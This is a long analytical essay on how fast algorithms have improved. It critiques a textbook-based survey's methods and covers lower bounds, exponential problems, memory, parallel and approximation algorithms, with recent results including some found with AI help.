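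Measuring worst-case complexity creates a similar problem for SAT and linear programming. SAT solvers still take exponential time on the hardest formulas, so under the survey's rules the progress from Grasp to Kissat would count as zero. In linear programming, the ellipsoid method would count as a huge improvement although it is slow in practice, while the ninefold speedup of commercial solvers after 2001 would probably not count.

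Kadane recalls that he proposed his algorithm at a seminar on worst-case and average-case analysis. He and his colleagues wanted to compare the two because worst-case analysis seemed too pessimistic for linear programming and other problems.

### The draft with 128 families

The boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgement. The draft of the survey puts 25 algorithms in a single "Sorting" family, whereas the published version separates methods that compare items from methods that don't, and lists 18 algorithms in the first group.

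| | Draft | Published survey |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 128 | 113 |
| Exponential at first discovery | 27% | 31% |
| Improved by over 1,000% a year | 13% | 14% |
| Beat hardware at n = 1,000 | 17% | 18% |
| Beat hardware at n = 1 million | 30% | 30% |
| Beat hardware at n = 1 billion | 45% | 43% |
| Median rates at the three sizes | 6%, 15%, 28% | 6%, 15%, 28% |
| Size at which the median beats hardware | 1.23 trillion | 1.06 trillion |
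| Known families improved in the 1970s | 30% | 34% |

The results hardly change, even though the draft also measured matrix problems differently. It defined n as the number of rows rather than the number of entries, so a matrix with n = 1 million had a trillion entries instead of a million. If a new algorithm cuts the steps for an N by N matrix from N³ to N^2.5, the improvement at n = 1 million is 1,000-fold by the draft's measure and 32-fold by the published version's. Either there are too few matrix problems to affect the totals, or most of them stay on the same side of the hardware baseline under both measures.

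The two versions use the same textbooks and mostly the same histories, so their agreement is reassuring only about how the researchers grouped and measured the problems. If textbooks are a biased source, both versions share that bias. The same applies to the 118 families in the group's later studies, which Rome and colleagues got by clearing up ambiguities in the classification.

### Choosing a different hardware baseline

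The share of algorithm families that improved faster than hardware depends on hardware as much as on algorithms, and single-processor performance grew much faster in the 1990s than it does now. Thompson (2020) showed this slowdown in conference slides. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) covers much of the same period using results from successive versions of SPECInt, and fits a separate growth rate to each version.

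| Data | Period or benchmark version | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey baseline | 1978–2017 | about 32% |
| Thompson | 1994–2003 | 52% |
| Thompson | 2003–2011 | 23% |
| Thompson | 2011–2015 | 12% |
| Thompson | 2015–2018 | 4% |
| Shape of Code | 1995 version | 26% |
| Shape of Code | 2000 version | 14% |
| Shape of Code | 2007 version | 14% |
| Shape of Code | 2017 version | 10.5% |

The two sources differ by a factor of two for the late 1990s, perhaps because Shape of Code fits a line through results for many desktop-class computers, including ordinary ones. Both show that growth slowed sharply in the early 2000s. Growth in performance per dollar also slowed, from 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013, by Thompson's figures.

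With a baseline of 14 percent, about half of the families, instead of 30 percent, would beat hardware at n = 1 million. With a baseline of 4 percent, the median family would beat it even at n = 1,000. With the late-1990s baseline of 52 percent, the median family would lose to hardware at all three sizes. Whether algorithms for these problems typically beat hardware therefore depends on the baseline chosen.

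The lower baselines are an unfair comparison, though, because they use recent hardware growth, while the algorithm rates are averages over decades that include the burst of discoveries in the 1970s. Both kinds of progress have slowed, so a fair test would compare them over the same years.

SPECInt also leaves out the hardware that has grown most in importance. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, included cloud computing and new types of chip, and found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed. For problems that run well on graphics processors, the baseline should be higher than SPECInt suggests, and fewer families would beat it. But many algorithms must run their steps in sequence and gain little from graphics processors.

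### Brute force as the starting point

The survey measures each family from its first algorithm, which is often the definition of the problem turned into a program. According to Kadane, Grenander was studying images when he posed the one-dimensional subarray problem as a simpler version of a two-dimensional one. He knew that brute force takes n³ steps, but had already found an n² method by the time he discussed the problem with others. The family's starting point is therefore the cubic method, even though it was hardly ever the best one available.

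The table shows how the rate for a million numbers depends on the starting point, with years counted to 2021.

| Starting point | Improvement up to Kadane's algorithm | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force, 1977 | 1 trillion | 87% |
| Grenander, 1977 | 1 million | 37% |
| Shamos, 1978 | 20 | 7% |

Algorithms for this problem improved faster than the 32 percent hardware baseline if we measure from either 1977 method, but far more slowly if we measure from the method Shamos found a year later. The 43,000-fold figure for linear programming also has a starting point that makes progress look larger, but people were at least using the 1988 solver for real work.

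Starting from an exponential-time algorithm exaggerates the rate of improvement much more. A thousand items allow about 10⁵⁹⁷ binary search trees. If the naive program has to check them all, the n log n method is an improvement of nearly a trillion-fold a year when spread over the fifty years from 1971 to 2021. The new method made large trees practical, but nobody's program ever got faster by that factor. The survey ignores improvements that leave a calculation impossible, but counts the full speedup when an improvement makes an impossible calculation possible.

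This distorts the medians less than it might seem. A median depends only on which families are above and below it, so it would be the same whether the top 14 percent improved by a thousand percent a year or by a trillion. Inflation matters more in ordinary families like maximum subarray, where a more realistic starting point could move a family from above the median or the hardware baseline to below it.

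The rule for exponential algorithms can also have the opposite effect and hide progress. Suppose a new method takes 2^n steps instead of n factorial (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). For 20 items, a machine that performs a billion steps per second would need about 77 years with the old method and a thousandth of a second with the new one. The survey's smallest input has a thousand items, for which both methods are far too slow to use, so this improvement counts as zero. The half of families with little or no improvement may therefore include problems with enormous gains on small inputs.

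### Are textbook problems typical?

Sherry and Thompson avoided the most obvious selection effect by taking problems from textbooks rather than picking them for their speedups. But the textbook writers had their own reasons for including those problems.

One reason is that problems whose algorithms have improved are useful for teaching. The maximum subarray problem has scientific uses, such as analysing DNA and heart signals, but Kadane attributes most of its popularity to job interviews and teaching. It is easy to state, and its solution is a simple example of dynamic programming, a general technique that builds an answer from the answers to smaller versions of the problem. Students would learn much less from a problem on which brute force was already the best method. If textbooks favour problems that have seen progress, the survey's sample would overstate how much algorithms typically improve,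 for much the same reason as the showcase domains do.

Textbooks also favour settled material. An author can explain a problem more neatly once researchers agree on the best method, and by then most of the progress is over. Problems whose algorithms were still improving quickly in the 2010s would be less likely to appear. This would make the survey underestimate recent progress and could explain part of the decline after the 1970s.

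Using books from every decade reduces both biases. An author writing in the 1960s could not have chosen a problem because of the progress it made in the 1970s. A stricter test would avoid hindsight altogether by taking problems only from the early books and measuring only later improvements.

The survey only includes problems with at least one research paper, so its sample leans towards problems that experts have worked on. Most code in ordinary programs solves small, specific tasks that no researcher has studied, and the survey gives no evidence of how fast algorithms for those tasks improve.

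The survey also gives every family the same weight. In the 118-family version of the list that Rome and colleagues use, comparison sorting, which nearly every large program relies on, counts as much as coset enumeration, a calculation in abstract algebra. Weighting families by the computing time people spend on them would better describe what users gained, and could raise or lower the median.

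## Why half of the surveyed problems show no speedup

Just under half of the families in the survey, about 50, improved little or not at all. Sherry and Thompson suggest that researchers may have paid these problems little attention, that the algorithms may already have been the best possible, or that the problems may still be intractable at the sizes studied. Neglected problems support the sceptics, because their algorithms could have improved and didn't. But if the first published algorithm was already the best possible, the survey shows no improvement because none was possible. And where every known algorithm is exponential, the survey records no improvement even if people can now solve far larger cases than before.

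### Problems with no room to improve

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can solve a problem in fewer than a stated number of steps. The standard example is sorting by comparisons. Three names can be arranged in 3! = 6 orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons give at most four combinations of results, too few to tell six orders apart. Any comparison sort therefore needs at least three comparisons in the worst case.

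k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders, and n names have n! orders. Sorting them therefore takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, a number that grows like n log n. For 1,000 names, the minimum is 8,530. Merge sort never needs more than 8,977, so no other comparison method can improve on its worst case by more than about 5 percent.

The proof covers only methods that compare items. Counting sort escapes it by using whole numbers directly as positions in a table.

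Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, searched the literature for lower bounds on all 113 families. Liu started from the papers on each family's algorithms, followed citations in both directions, and recorded each bound, its date and any unproven assumption behind it. Dividing the number of steps the best algorithm takes by the best lower bound shows how much room for improvement remains.

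| Remaining gap | Share of families | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At most a constant factor | 64% | n log n steps, with a bound of n log n |
| Less than a factor of n | 15% | n log n steps, with a bound of n |
| A factor of n or more, but polynomial | about 17% | n⁴ steps, with a bound of n² |
| Exponential | about 4% | exponential steps, with a bound of n |

Many of these bounds are trivial because they follow from the fact that any program has to read its whole input. A trivial bound can still be tight, as it is for the maximum subarray problem.

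The fact that 64 percent of the families are optimal does not by itself explain why half show no speedup, because a family can be optimal today after improving enormously. One of the survey's most improved families, for example, is finding the order for multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest scalar multiplications. For three matrices of sizes 6 × 5, 5 × 8 and 8 × 4, starting with the first pair takes 432 multiplications and starting with the second pair takes 280. Checking every order takes exponential time as the chain grows. Godbole published a cubic method in 1973, Hu and Shing reached n log n in the early 1980s, and Ramanan proved in the 1990s that no method can do better.

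Optimality explains a lack of speedup only if the first algorithm was already optimal, and Liu doesn't count how often that happened. Sherry and Thompson's data give a rough upper limit on the number of such cases. In about 21 families (19 percent), the first algorithm took n log n steps or fewer, which left little room for improvement.

Liu's main question was why progress slowed after the 1970s, and the 64 percent of families that are already optimal are more relevant to that. About 7 percent of families improved in the 2010s, compared with 33 percent in the 1970s by Liu's count. If all the 2010s improvements were in the roughly 41 families that are not yet optimal, about a fifth of those families improved. That is still well below the 1970s rate, which also included some families that were already optimal. Having fewer families left to improve therefore seems to explain a good part of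 the slowdown, but not all of it.

### Is it 64 percent or around half?

Later papers from the same group report Liu's result differently. Rome and colleagues repeat the 64 percent, while Li and colleagues write that "around half" of the problems have optimal algorithms. Both papers survey 118 families but describe Liu's data, which cover 113. They cite the same two works, Liu's thesis and an unpublished 2023 working paper, so the working paper may contain revised counts.

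The difference could also come from how exponential problems are counted. Liu counts every NP-hard problem (one at least as hard as SAT) as having a tight bound. In 22 of the 113 families, both the best algorithm and the lower bound are in the exponential category. Removing these 22 from the 64 percent, or about 72 families, leaves 50. That is 44 percent of all families or 55 percent of the other 91, and either could fairly be called "around half".

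The lower figure is closer to what most readers understand by "optimal". For sorting, the bound and the best method differ by a few percent. For an NP-hard problem, "tight" means only that both are exponential, a category that includes 2^n and 1.1^n. For 100 items, 2^n is about 10³⁰ steps and 1.1^n is about 14,000.

#### Bounds that depend on conjectures

About 15 percent of the lower bounds depend on unproven conjectures. Most of these assume that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions are quick to check have no polynomial-time algorithm. This assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems, though Liu treats it as giving them an exponential lower bound. An algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps, for example, is slower than polynomial time but faster than exponential time.

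An exponential bound requires a stronger assumption about SAT. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the assumption that solving 3-SAT, the version with three variables per clause, takes at least exponentially many steps. The strong version (SETH) adds that as clauses get longer, no algorithm stays substantially faster than trying all 2^N combinations of values for N variables.

SETH also yields bounds for much easier problems. Sequence alignment asks how many single-letter edits turn one string into another, and biologists use it to compare DNA. A method from 1968 takes n² steps for strings of length n. In 2015, two teams showed that this is essentially the best possible if SETH is true. The argument runs as follows:

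1. Take a SAT formula with N variables and convert it into two strings of about 2^(N/2) letters each, built so that the number of edits reveals whether the formula has a solution.
2. Suppose someone had an alignment method that takes n^1.9 steps.
3. Running it on these strings would settle the formula in about 2^(0.95N) steps, which SETH rules out.

Researchers had therefore been using a nearly optimal method for 47 years before anyone had evidence that it was one.

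These conditional bounds are less secure than the sorting bound. In October 2026, OpenAI announced three results, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ science discoveries in math, computer science and physics* (2026) describes one of them as challenging ETH. If ETH is false, SETH is false too, and sequence alignment could have room for improvement.

One of Liu's conditional lower bounds already looks wrong for the ordinary version of its problem. The maximum flow problem is to find how much of something, such as water or data, a network can carry between two points. Liu lists a lower bound of n² that depends on SETH. In 2022, a year after this family looked finished, a team that included Li Chen and Rasmus Kyng published a large improvement, a method that takes only slightly more than linear time when the capacities are whole numbers of moderate size. Unless SETH is false,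 the n² bound must apply only to a harder version of the problem.

### Exponential problems score zero

About half of the zeros probably come from the survey's rule that replacing one exponential algorithm with another counts as no improvement. Under this rule, Liu's 22 exponential families should all score zero, and the four families with an exponential gap might too. Sherry and Thompson's own percentages give a similar number. Thirty-one percent of families began with an exponential algorithm and 14 percent had extreme gains, typically by moving to a polynomial one, which leaves about 19 families still exponential.

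Adding the 21 or so families that started with n log n steps or fewer brings the total to 40 to 47 of the 50 zeros. This is an upper estimate, since some of those 21 may have improved a little. Even so, neglected problems seem to be a minority of the zeros, so the finding that half of the families barely improved is weaker evidence of stagnation than it looks.

SAT is not among the 113 families, but it would score zero too. Szeider's *Parameterized Complexity of SAT and Related Problems* cites a 2005 method that solves 3-SAT with N variables in about 1.364^N steps. The table compares this method with trying every combination, on a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

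| Variables | Trying all 2^N combinations | The 2005 method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 8 hours |
| 200 | 5 × 10⁴³ years | 29 billion years |
| 1,000 | about 10²⁸⁴ years | about 10¹¹⁸ years |

The better method makes a previously impossible calculation possible at 100 variables, but the improvement counts as zero at 1,000, the survey's smallest input size. That score is correct for a worst-case formula with 1,000 variables.

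Worst-case bounds greatly overstate how long SAT solvers take on many of the formulas that engineers want to solve. Solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables and clauses, according to Szeider, even though the worst-case bound on running time for a formula with 200 variables is twice the age of the universe. The usual explanation is that industrial formulas have some hidden structure that solvers exploit. But Williams (2024) notes in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* that some practical formulas still take solvers exponential time, and lecture notes from the University of Waterloo mention problems with fewer than 100 variables that no current algorithm can solve in a reasonable time.

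The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, shows the same split as SAT. It is in the survey, and every known exact algorithm for it is exponential. In 1954 George Dantzig and two colleagues found the best tour of 49 American cities. Li and colleagues mention a solved case with 85,900 stops. That case took 136 years of processor time and an analysis specific to it, so it doesn't show that tours of this size are now easy to find. But a score of zero leaves out the progress from 49 stops to 85,900.

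Some of the other exponential families may have seen similar progress in practice and some probably have not, but the survey can't show which. To find out, someone would have to run old and new programs on real cases of each problem, as Biere and colleagues did for SAT.

### Linear programming and factoring under the same rules

Linear programming is the opposite case. The simplex method usually needs few steps, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it visits every corner of a distorted cube. With 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints, the input is a million numbers, and the cube has 2^1,000 corners, or about 10³⁰¹. The first method guaranteed to run in polynomial time, the ellipsoid method, appeared only at the end of the 1970s, according to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

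The survey's rules would count the move from simplex to ellipsoid in full. Even if ellipsoid needed 10¹⁶ steps, the improvement would be a factor of 10²⁸⁵, or several thousand-fold a year from 1947 to 2021. That would put linear programming among the 14 percent of families with extreme gains. Yet the measured speedup in software came largely from better versions of simplex, which is the worse method in theory. Linear programming is thus a success by either measure, but the two measures record almost entirely different progress.

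Factoring is harder to classify. Algorithm Wiki's *Integer Factoring* starts with trial division, which takes 2^(n/2) steps for an n-bit number. Excluding quantum algorithms, it ends with the number field sieve, whose running time is between polynomial and exponential. The survey's rule for exponential algorithms doesn't clearly cover this change, so factoring can be scored in two ways.

For a 1,000-bit number, trial division takes about 10¹⁵⁰ steps and the sieve's formula gives about 10²⁶. If the survey counts that improvement, the gain averages about 3,400 percent a year from 1940 to 2021. Counting it seems fair, since factoring a number of this size is now possible, though it takes a very large amount of computation. For a million-bit number, the sieve's formula gives about 10⁴¹⁸ steps, which is still too many to attempt, so by Sherry and Thompson's reasoning the score should be zero.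 Factoring would then show its largest gain at the smallest input size, the reverse of the survey's usual pattern.

The wiki entry's dates are also unreliable. It lists the special number field sieve, a version for numbers of a particular form, under 1940, although Pollard proposed the idea in 1988. It also lists a method named after Euler, who died in 1783, under 1940. That year looks like a placeholder, perhaps because the survey ignores earlier years. Wrong dates for later methods matter less for yearly rates, which run from a family's first algorithm, but they would distort any count of improvements by decade.

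| Problem | Likely score under the survey's rules | Progress in practice |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Zero | Large gains on industrial formulas since the 1990s |
| Linear programming | Extreme, mostly from one discovery around 1979 | 3,300 times faster from 1988 to 2004, then much slower progress |
| Factoring | Extreme at 1,000 bits, zero at a million | Roughly 28 to 66% a year from 1990 to 2009 |

None of the three scores is close to the rate measured in practice, so it is risky to attribute the difference between a showcase domain's measured speedup and the survey's median to selection.

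Factoring also differs from SAT and linear programming in how much it could still improve. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and Liu found only trivial lower bounds for it. The survey splits factoring into two families, so it should account for two of the four families with an exponential gap.

### Stalled problems that moved

A problem can also show no speedup, or stop improving for decades, because researchers tried and failed to find a faster algorithm. Researchers have made progress on several such problems since 2025, in some cases with help from AI. Most of these advances matter far more in theory than in practice.

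#### Shortest paths

Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959, finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. It visits points in order of their distance from the start, so it effectively sorts them. With good data structures it takes about m + n log n steps for n points and m links. A program that reports only the distances can avoid some of the sorting. The lower bound on sorting, which made Dijkstra's running time look hard to beat, applies only to programs that have to produce the order.

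In 2025, Ran Duan of Tsinghua University and four colleagues used this to get an algorithm that takes m (log n)^(2/3) steps on networks with one-way links. In November 2026, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost*, by Iman Gholami and MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi, gave one that takes an expected m + n log log log n steps on networks with two-way links. The triple logarithm is about 2 for a million points and hardly grows after that, so this is nearly as fast as reading the network once.

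The table shows how much these advances save on a network with a million points and five million links, assuming leading constants of 1. It also includes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point.

| Problem | Year | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, one-way links | 2025 | 25 million | 37 million |
| Shortest paths, two-way links | 2026 | 25 million | 7 million |
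| Minimum spanning tree | 2026 | at most 20 million | 5 million |

The 2025 method is slower than Dijkstra's on this network. With five links per point, it needs fewer steps only above roughly 10³³ points. With two links per point, it would be about 1.5 times as fast if its constant factor were no larger than Dijkstra's, but such a complicated method probably has a larger one. The 2026 method saves a factor of 3.5 in theory, which a larger constant factor could also easily cancel. Route planners save more time by computing shortcuts through the map in advance.

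#### Minimum spanning trees

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song settled a decades-old open question in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They credit the main ideas to OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, and they verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

The practical gain is small because earlier methods were already close to linear time. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published a method whose running time grows as m times the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most 4 for any network that could exist. Even a fourfold speedup would add less than 2 percentage points to the family's yearly rate of improvement since 1940. A method that makes random choices has also run in linear time since the 1990s, but programmers still mostly use simpler methods from the 1950s.

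Because of the new result, this family's improvement could be dated either to 2002, when Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published their algorithm, or to 2026, when its speed became known. They proved that the algorithm was within a constant factor of the best possible, but could not say how long it takes. If a linear-time method based on comparing link costs exists, theirs must be linear too.

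#### Matching and matrices

The survey doesn't count parallel speedups. In June 2026, Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf found one for bipartite matching, settling a question open since the 1980s. Bipartite matching is the problem of deciding whether everyone in one group can pair off with an acceptable partner from another. With enough processors, it takes time polynomial in log n instead of polynomial in n (Aaronson, 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). This speedup is unlikely to help ordinary programs, since it can require far more processors than anyone has.

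Small matrix multiplication had gone even longer without improvement. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

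Saving one multiplication in 49 cuts the number of multiplications by 2 percent. Applied repeatedly, the saving lowers the exponent of Strassen's method from about 2.81 to 2.79, but theoretical methods with exponents below 2.4 have existed since the late 1980s. The discovery would therefore count as no improvement in the survey. Extra additions and memory traffic could also cancel out a 2 percent saving in a real program.

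The same system did make some programs faster in another way. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better method of dividing large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the company's chips. This sped up an important part of the Gemini training code by 23 percent and cut the models' total training time by 1 percent. The number of arithmetic steps stayed the same, so this would also count as zero improvement in the survey.

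## Progress in memory use, parallel methods and approximation

Saving memory, splitting a job between processors and accepting a slightly wrong answer can all make a program more useful, but the 2021 survey didn't measure any of these. Jayson Lynch, who works with Thompson at MIT, told a conference that approximation and parallel hardware offer ways around the lower bounds that limit exact algorithms (Gill, 2024, in *CCC @ AAAS*). Lynch, Thompson and their students have studied memory use, parallel methods and approximation for nearly the same problems as the 2021 survey, so we can check how much progress it left out.

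### Memory

Auxiliary space is the memory an algorithm uses beyond its input and output. Merge sort usually copies items into a second list, so sorting a million names needs room for another million entries. Heapsort, which dates from 1964, rearranges the list in place and needs room for only a few extra entries, however long the list is.

In *The Space Race*, Rome and colleagues (2023) collected the auxiliary space of more than 800 algorithms for 118 problems. Only 14 percent of the original papers gave a figure, and later works analysed another 9 percent, so the researchers had to derive 638 of the figures themselves.

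Nearly 80 percent of the problems never improved asymptotically in memory. That is a larger share than for running time, but memory use had less room to improve. Today 84 percent of the problems need linear memory or less, while only 39 percent can be solved in linear time or less. Storing a value takes at least one step, so an algorithm that finishes quickly rarely uses much memory.

An algorithm with linear auxiliary space could still improve to constant space, but the benefit is smaller than the score suggests. For a million names, switching from merge sort to heapsort cuts auxiliary space by a factor of about a million. Total memory only halves, from two million entries to one million, because the list itself still has to be stored.

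Memory use has far more room to improve in the other 16 percent of problems. Most need at least n² words of memory for an input of n items, so an input of 64,000 items fills 32 gigabytes. A few need exponential memory, and an input of 37 items fills a terabyte. Rome and colleagues name ten problems on which they expect progress once researchers pay attention to memory.

#### The comparison with memory chips

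The team estimates that the access speed of memory chips has improved by 3 percent a year since 2000 and their capacity by 24 percent. Every problem that improved in memory use improved faster than access speed, and most also improved faster than capacity.

Almost any asymptotic improvement would outpace memory access speed, which grows by a factor of only 4.4 over fifty years at 3 percent a year. Even a saving of log n is a factor of 10 for a thousand items. Memory capacity is harder to outpace, since growth of 24 percent a year compounds to a factor of about 47,000 over the same period.

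The result also depends on the comparison's end date, as it does for the maximum subarray problem. Rome and colleagues end the comparison when the current best algorithm appeared, which favours the algorithms because chips kept improving afterwards. In his thesis, Rome concludes that memory use overall improved more slowly than memory hardware. The two results are compatible because memory use didn't improve at all for most problems.

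Using less memory speeds up a program mainly when the data shrinks enough to fit in the processor's cache. It doesn't always help, because a program can store only a few values and still read them millions of times.

#### Trading memory for time

In the maximum subarray problem, Shamos's method was much faster than Grenander's but needed slightly more memory, because it has to keep track of the halves it has not finished, about 20 at a time for a million numbers. By the survey's dates, this tradeoff lasted only from 1978 until 1982, when Kadane's algorithm improved on Shamos's in both speed and memory.

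The trade-off between time and memory is harsher for the travelling salesman problem. Twenty places allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips. Checking them all takes almost no memory, but about two years at a billion trips per second. A method from 1962 stores the shortest route through every subset of the places and builds longer routes from shorter ones. It takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps and stores about n × 2ⁿ values. For 20 places, it needs less than half a second and 170 megabytes. For 40 places, it needs 20 days and 350 terabytes, so most users would run out of memory well before the running time became impractical.

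Rome and colleagues find that 17 percent of the problems now have a tradeoff of this kind, where no single algorithm is best on both measures. The share has grown by nearly two percentage points per decade. Tradeoffs seem to be rarer among data structures, which are ways of organizing data for quick lookups and updates. Li, in *On Algorithmic Progress in Data Structures and Approximation Algorithms*, finds them in only 2 of 28 types.

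In 2025, Ryan Williams of MIT proved that any algorithm can be converted into a form that uses much less memory, according to Slashdot's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time*, which quotes Quanta Magazine. A computation that takes t steps on the simple machine in his proof can be done with about √(t log t) memory cells, or roughly 6 million for a trillion steps. The converted program can take astronomically longer, so the result doesn't help programmers.

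### Parallel methods

Adding up a million numbers takes 999,999 additions. One processor has to do them in sequence. With 500,000 processors, each can add one pair, then half of them can add the results in pairs, and so on, which gives the total after 20 rounds. Computer scientists call the number of operations the work, and the longest chain of operations that must wait for each other the span. Lecture slides from MIT define parallelism as work divided by span, which here is about 50,000. That is the largest speedup possible with any number of processors. The parallel method still performs all 999,999 additions.

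In *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, Tontici (2024) found that since the 1980s more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones. Li and colleagues, who summarize the thesis, report that over half of the problems have at least one parallel algorithm. Typical speedups are 10 or 100 times on a personal computer and about a million times on a supercomputer.

This progress is much broader than what the survey of exact sequential algorithms found in recent decades, but the speedups mostly reflect how many processors the user has. A millionfold speedup over forty years is 41 percent a year, well above the survey's SPECInt hardware baseline of 32 percent, but it takes around a million processors to achieve. The baseline mainly reflects single-core speed, so adding parallel speedups only to the algorithms' side would credit algorithms with gains from hardware that the baseline leaves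 out.

Many programs can't use the extra processors fully. Course notes from the University of Washington give the standard formula, Amdahl's law:

speedup on P processors = 1 ÷ (S + (1 − S) ÷ P)

If 10 percent of the work must run in sequence, 8 processors give a speedup of 4.7 and 100 processors give 9.2. The speedup can't exceed 10, however many processors are used.

Some parallel methods also add work. This can happen when finding every point that can be reached from a given start in a network of one-way links. With a million points and five million links, one processor can follow each link once, in about 6 million steps. Several processors can share the search, but they have to go outward one layer at a time, and a long, thin network can have nearly a million layers. Repeated matrix multiplication needs far fewer rounds but about 2 × 10¹⁹ steps in its ordinary form, so it would take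 more than three trillion processors to match the speed of the single one. Inefficient methods can need enormous numbers of processors for this reason, according to *Nearly Work-Efficient Parallel Algorithm for Digraph Reachability* (2017), which is about finding methods that add little work.

Parallelism helps least with exponential problems. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, a million processors let it handle only 20 more items in the same time. Lynch's suggestion therefore holds only in a limited sense for parallel hardware, which shortens the running time but doesn't change the lower bound on the number of steps.

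### Approximation

An approximation algorithm gains speed by allowing a bounded error. The bound can be a fixed amount or a ratio. For example, if the shortest possible route is 100 kilometres, an algorithm with a ratio of 1.5 finds a route of at most 150 kilometres.

The travelling salesman problem shows how much this can save. Nicos Christofides published a method with this guarantee in 1976:

1. Find the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every place. It is shorter than the best round trip, because removing one link from that trip leaves a set of links that connects everything.
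2. Some places now have an odd number of links. Join these in pairs, as cheaply as possible. This adds at most half the length of the best trip.
3. Walk along every link once and skip places already visited. If a direct route is never longer than a detour, skipping can't make the trip longer.

The method takes about n³ steps and gives a total at most 1.5 times the smallest possible. The table compares it with the exact method from 1962, assuming a billion steps per second and leading constants of 1.

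| Places | Exact | Within a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 seconds | 8 millionths of a second |
| 40 | 20 days | 64 millionths of a second |
| 60 | 130,000 years | 0.2 thousandths of a second |
| 1,000 | about 10²⁹⁰ years | 1 second |
| 100,000 | not worth writing out | 12 days |

Li and colleagues write that this kind of method handles 100,000 stops in minutes. If it took n³ steps, it would need a machine thousands of times faster than the one in the table to do that, so the claim only makes sense for programs that avoid the worst case.

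The condition in step 3 holds for distances on a map but often fails for air fares, where a connecting flight can cost less than a direct one. Without this condition, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the optimum unless P = NP. Even with it, the guarantee has hardly improved. In 2020, Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan finally got below 1.5, by a proven margin of about 10⁻³⁶.

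#### How many problems benefit

Li and colleagues report that about 20 percent of the 118 problems, or roughly 24, have benefited from approximation. This seems to conflict with their report that 85 to 90 percent show no noticeable speedup, which leaves only 12 to 18 problems with one.

The two figures measure different things, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. The first seems to count every problem for which approximation has ever brought a significant asymptotic improvement. The second compares the best approximation algorithm with the best exact one and spreads the ratio over all the years since the problem's first algorithm. A problem can therefore benefit for a time and still score zero if exact methods catch up. A small saving can also shrink to almost nothing when spread over sixty or eighty years.

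Finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network is a borderline case. For 1,000 points, the usual exact methods take about a billion steps. A method from 1999 takes about 100 million if the user accepts paths up to two links too long. That tenfold gain averages 4 percent a year over sixty years. The approximation gains nothing over an exact method based on fast matrix multiplication, which takes about as few steps in theory, though such methods are often impractical.

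In Li's earlier thesis, about a sixth of the problems with both exact and approximation algorithms gained immensely from approximation, and about half gained minimally. The 2026 paper has usable approximation algorithms for 28 problems. If the same proportions hold there, about 5 problems gained immensely, 9 moderately and 14 minimally. The immense and moderate groups together make up 12 percent of the full list, which fits the finding that 85 to 90 percent show no speedup.

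Most of the zeros come from problems with no usable approximation algorithms to compare. For 60 of the 118, the team found no approximation algorithms. Some of these are yes-or-no questions, such as whether two networks have the same structure, where "nearly right" has no clear meaning. Others have attracted too little interest. Another 30 had only algorithms the team could not use, for example because nobody had worked out their running time or error. These zeros are weak evidence that approximation would fail if researchers tried it.

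The team's rule also leaves out methods that work well without a proof. The best practical methods known for the travelling salesman problem usually come within a few percent of the shortest trip, far better than a factor of 1.5, but have no guarantee close to that. A survey of guarantees misses this progress, much as a survey of worst-case running times misses the progress of SAT solvers. Li and colleagues argue that approximations learned through deep learning will often lack guarantees and may be less robust than the algorithms they replace. That may be right, but a method without a guarantee can still be very accurate on the cases people care about.

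#### Limits on approximation

For some problems, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. One example is the set cover problem, which can involve finding the smallest number of radio masts that reach every town, given a list of possible sites. A quick method repeatedly picks the mast that reaches the most towns still without a signal. It can use more masts than necessary by a factor of up to roughly the natural logarithm of the number of towns, which is about 14 for a million towns. Researchers have proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably better factor unless P = NP.

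For many other problems, the limit depended until recently on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns networks in which every point needs one of k labels and every link has a rule, such as "this label must be one higher than that one", with 1 following k. Each rule allows exactly one label at one end of a link once the other end is labelled. If some labelling obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each label at one point and following the links. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard as soon as a few rules must fail, in that for large enough k it is NP-hard to tell a network where nearly all the rules can hold together from one where hardly any can.

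Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. For many problems, it is now certain that even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard.

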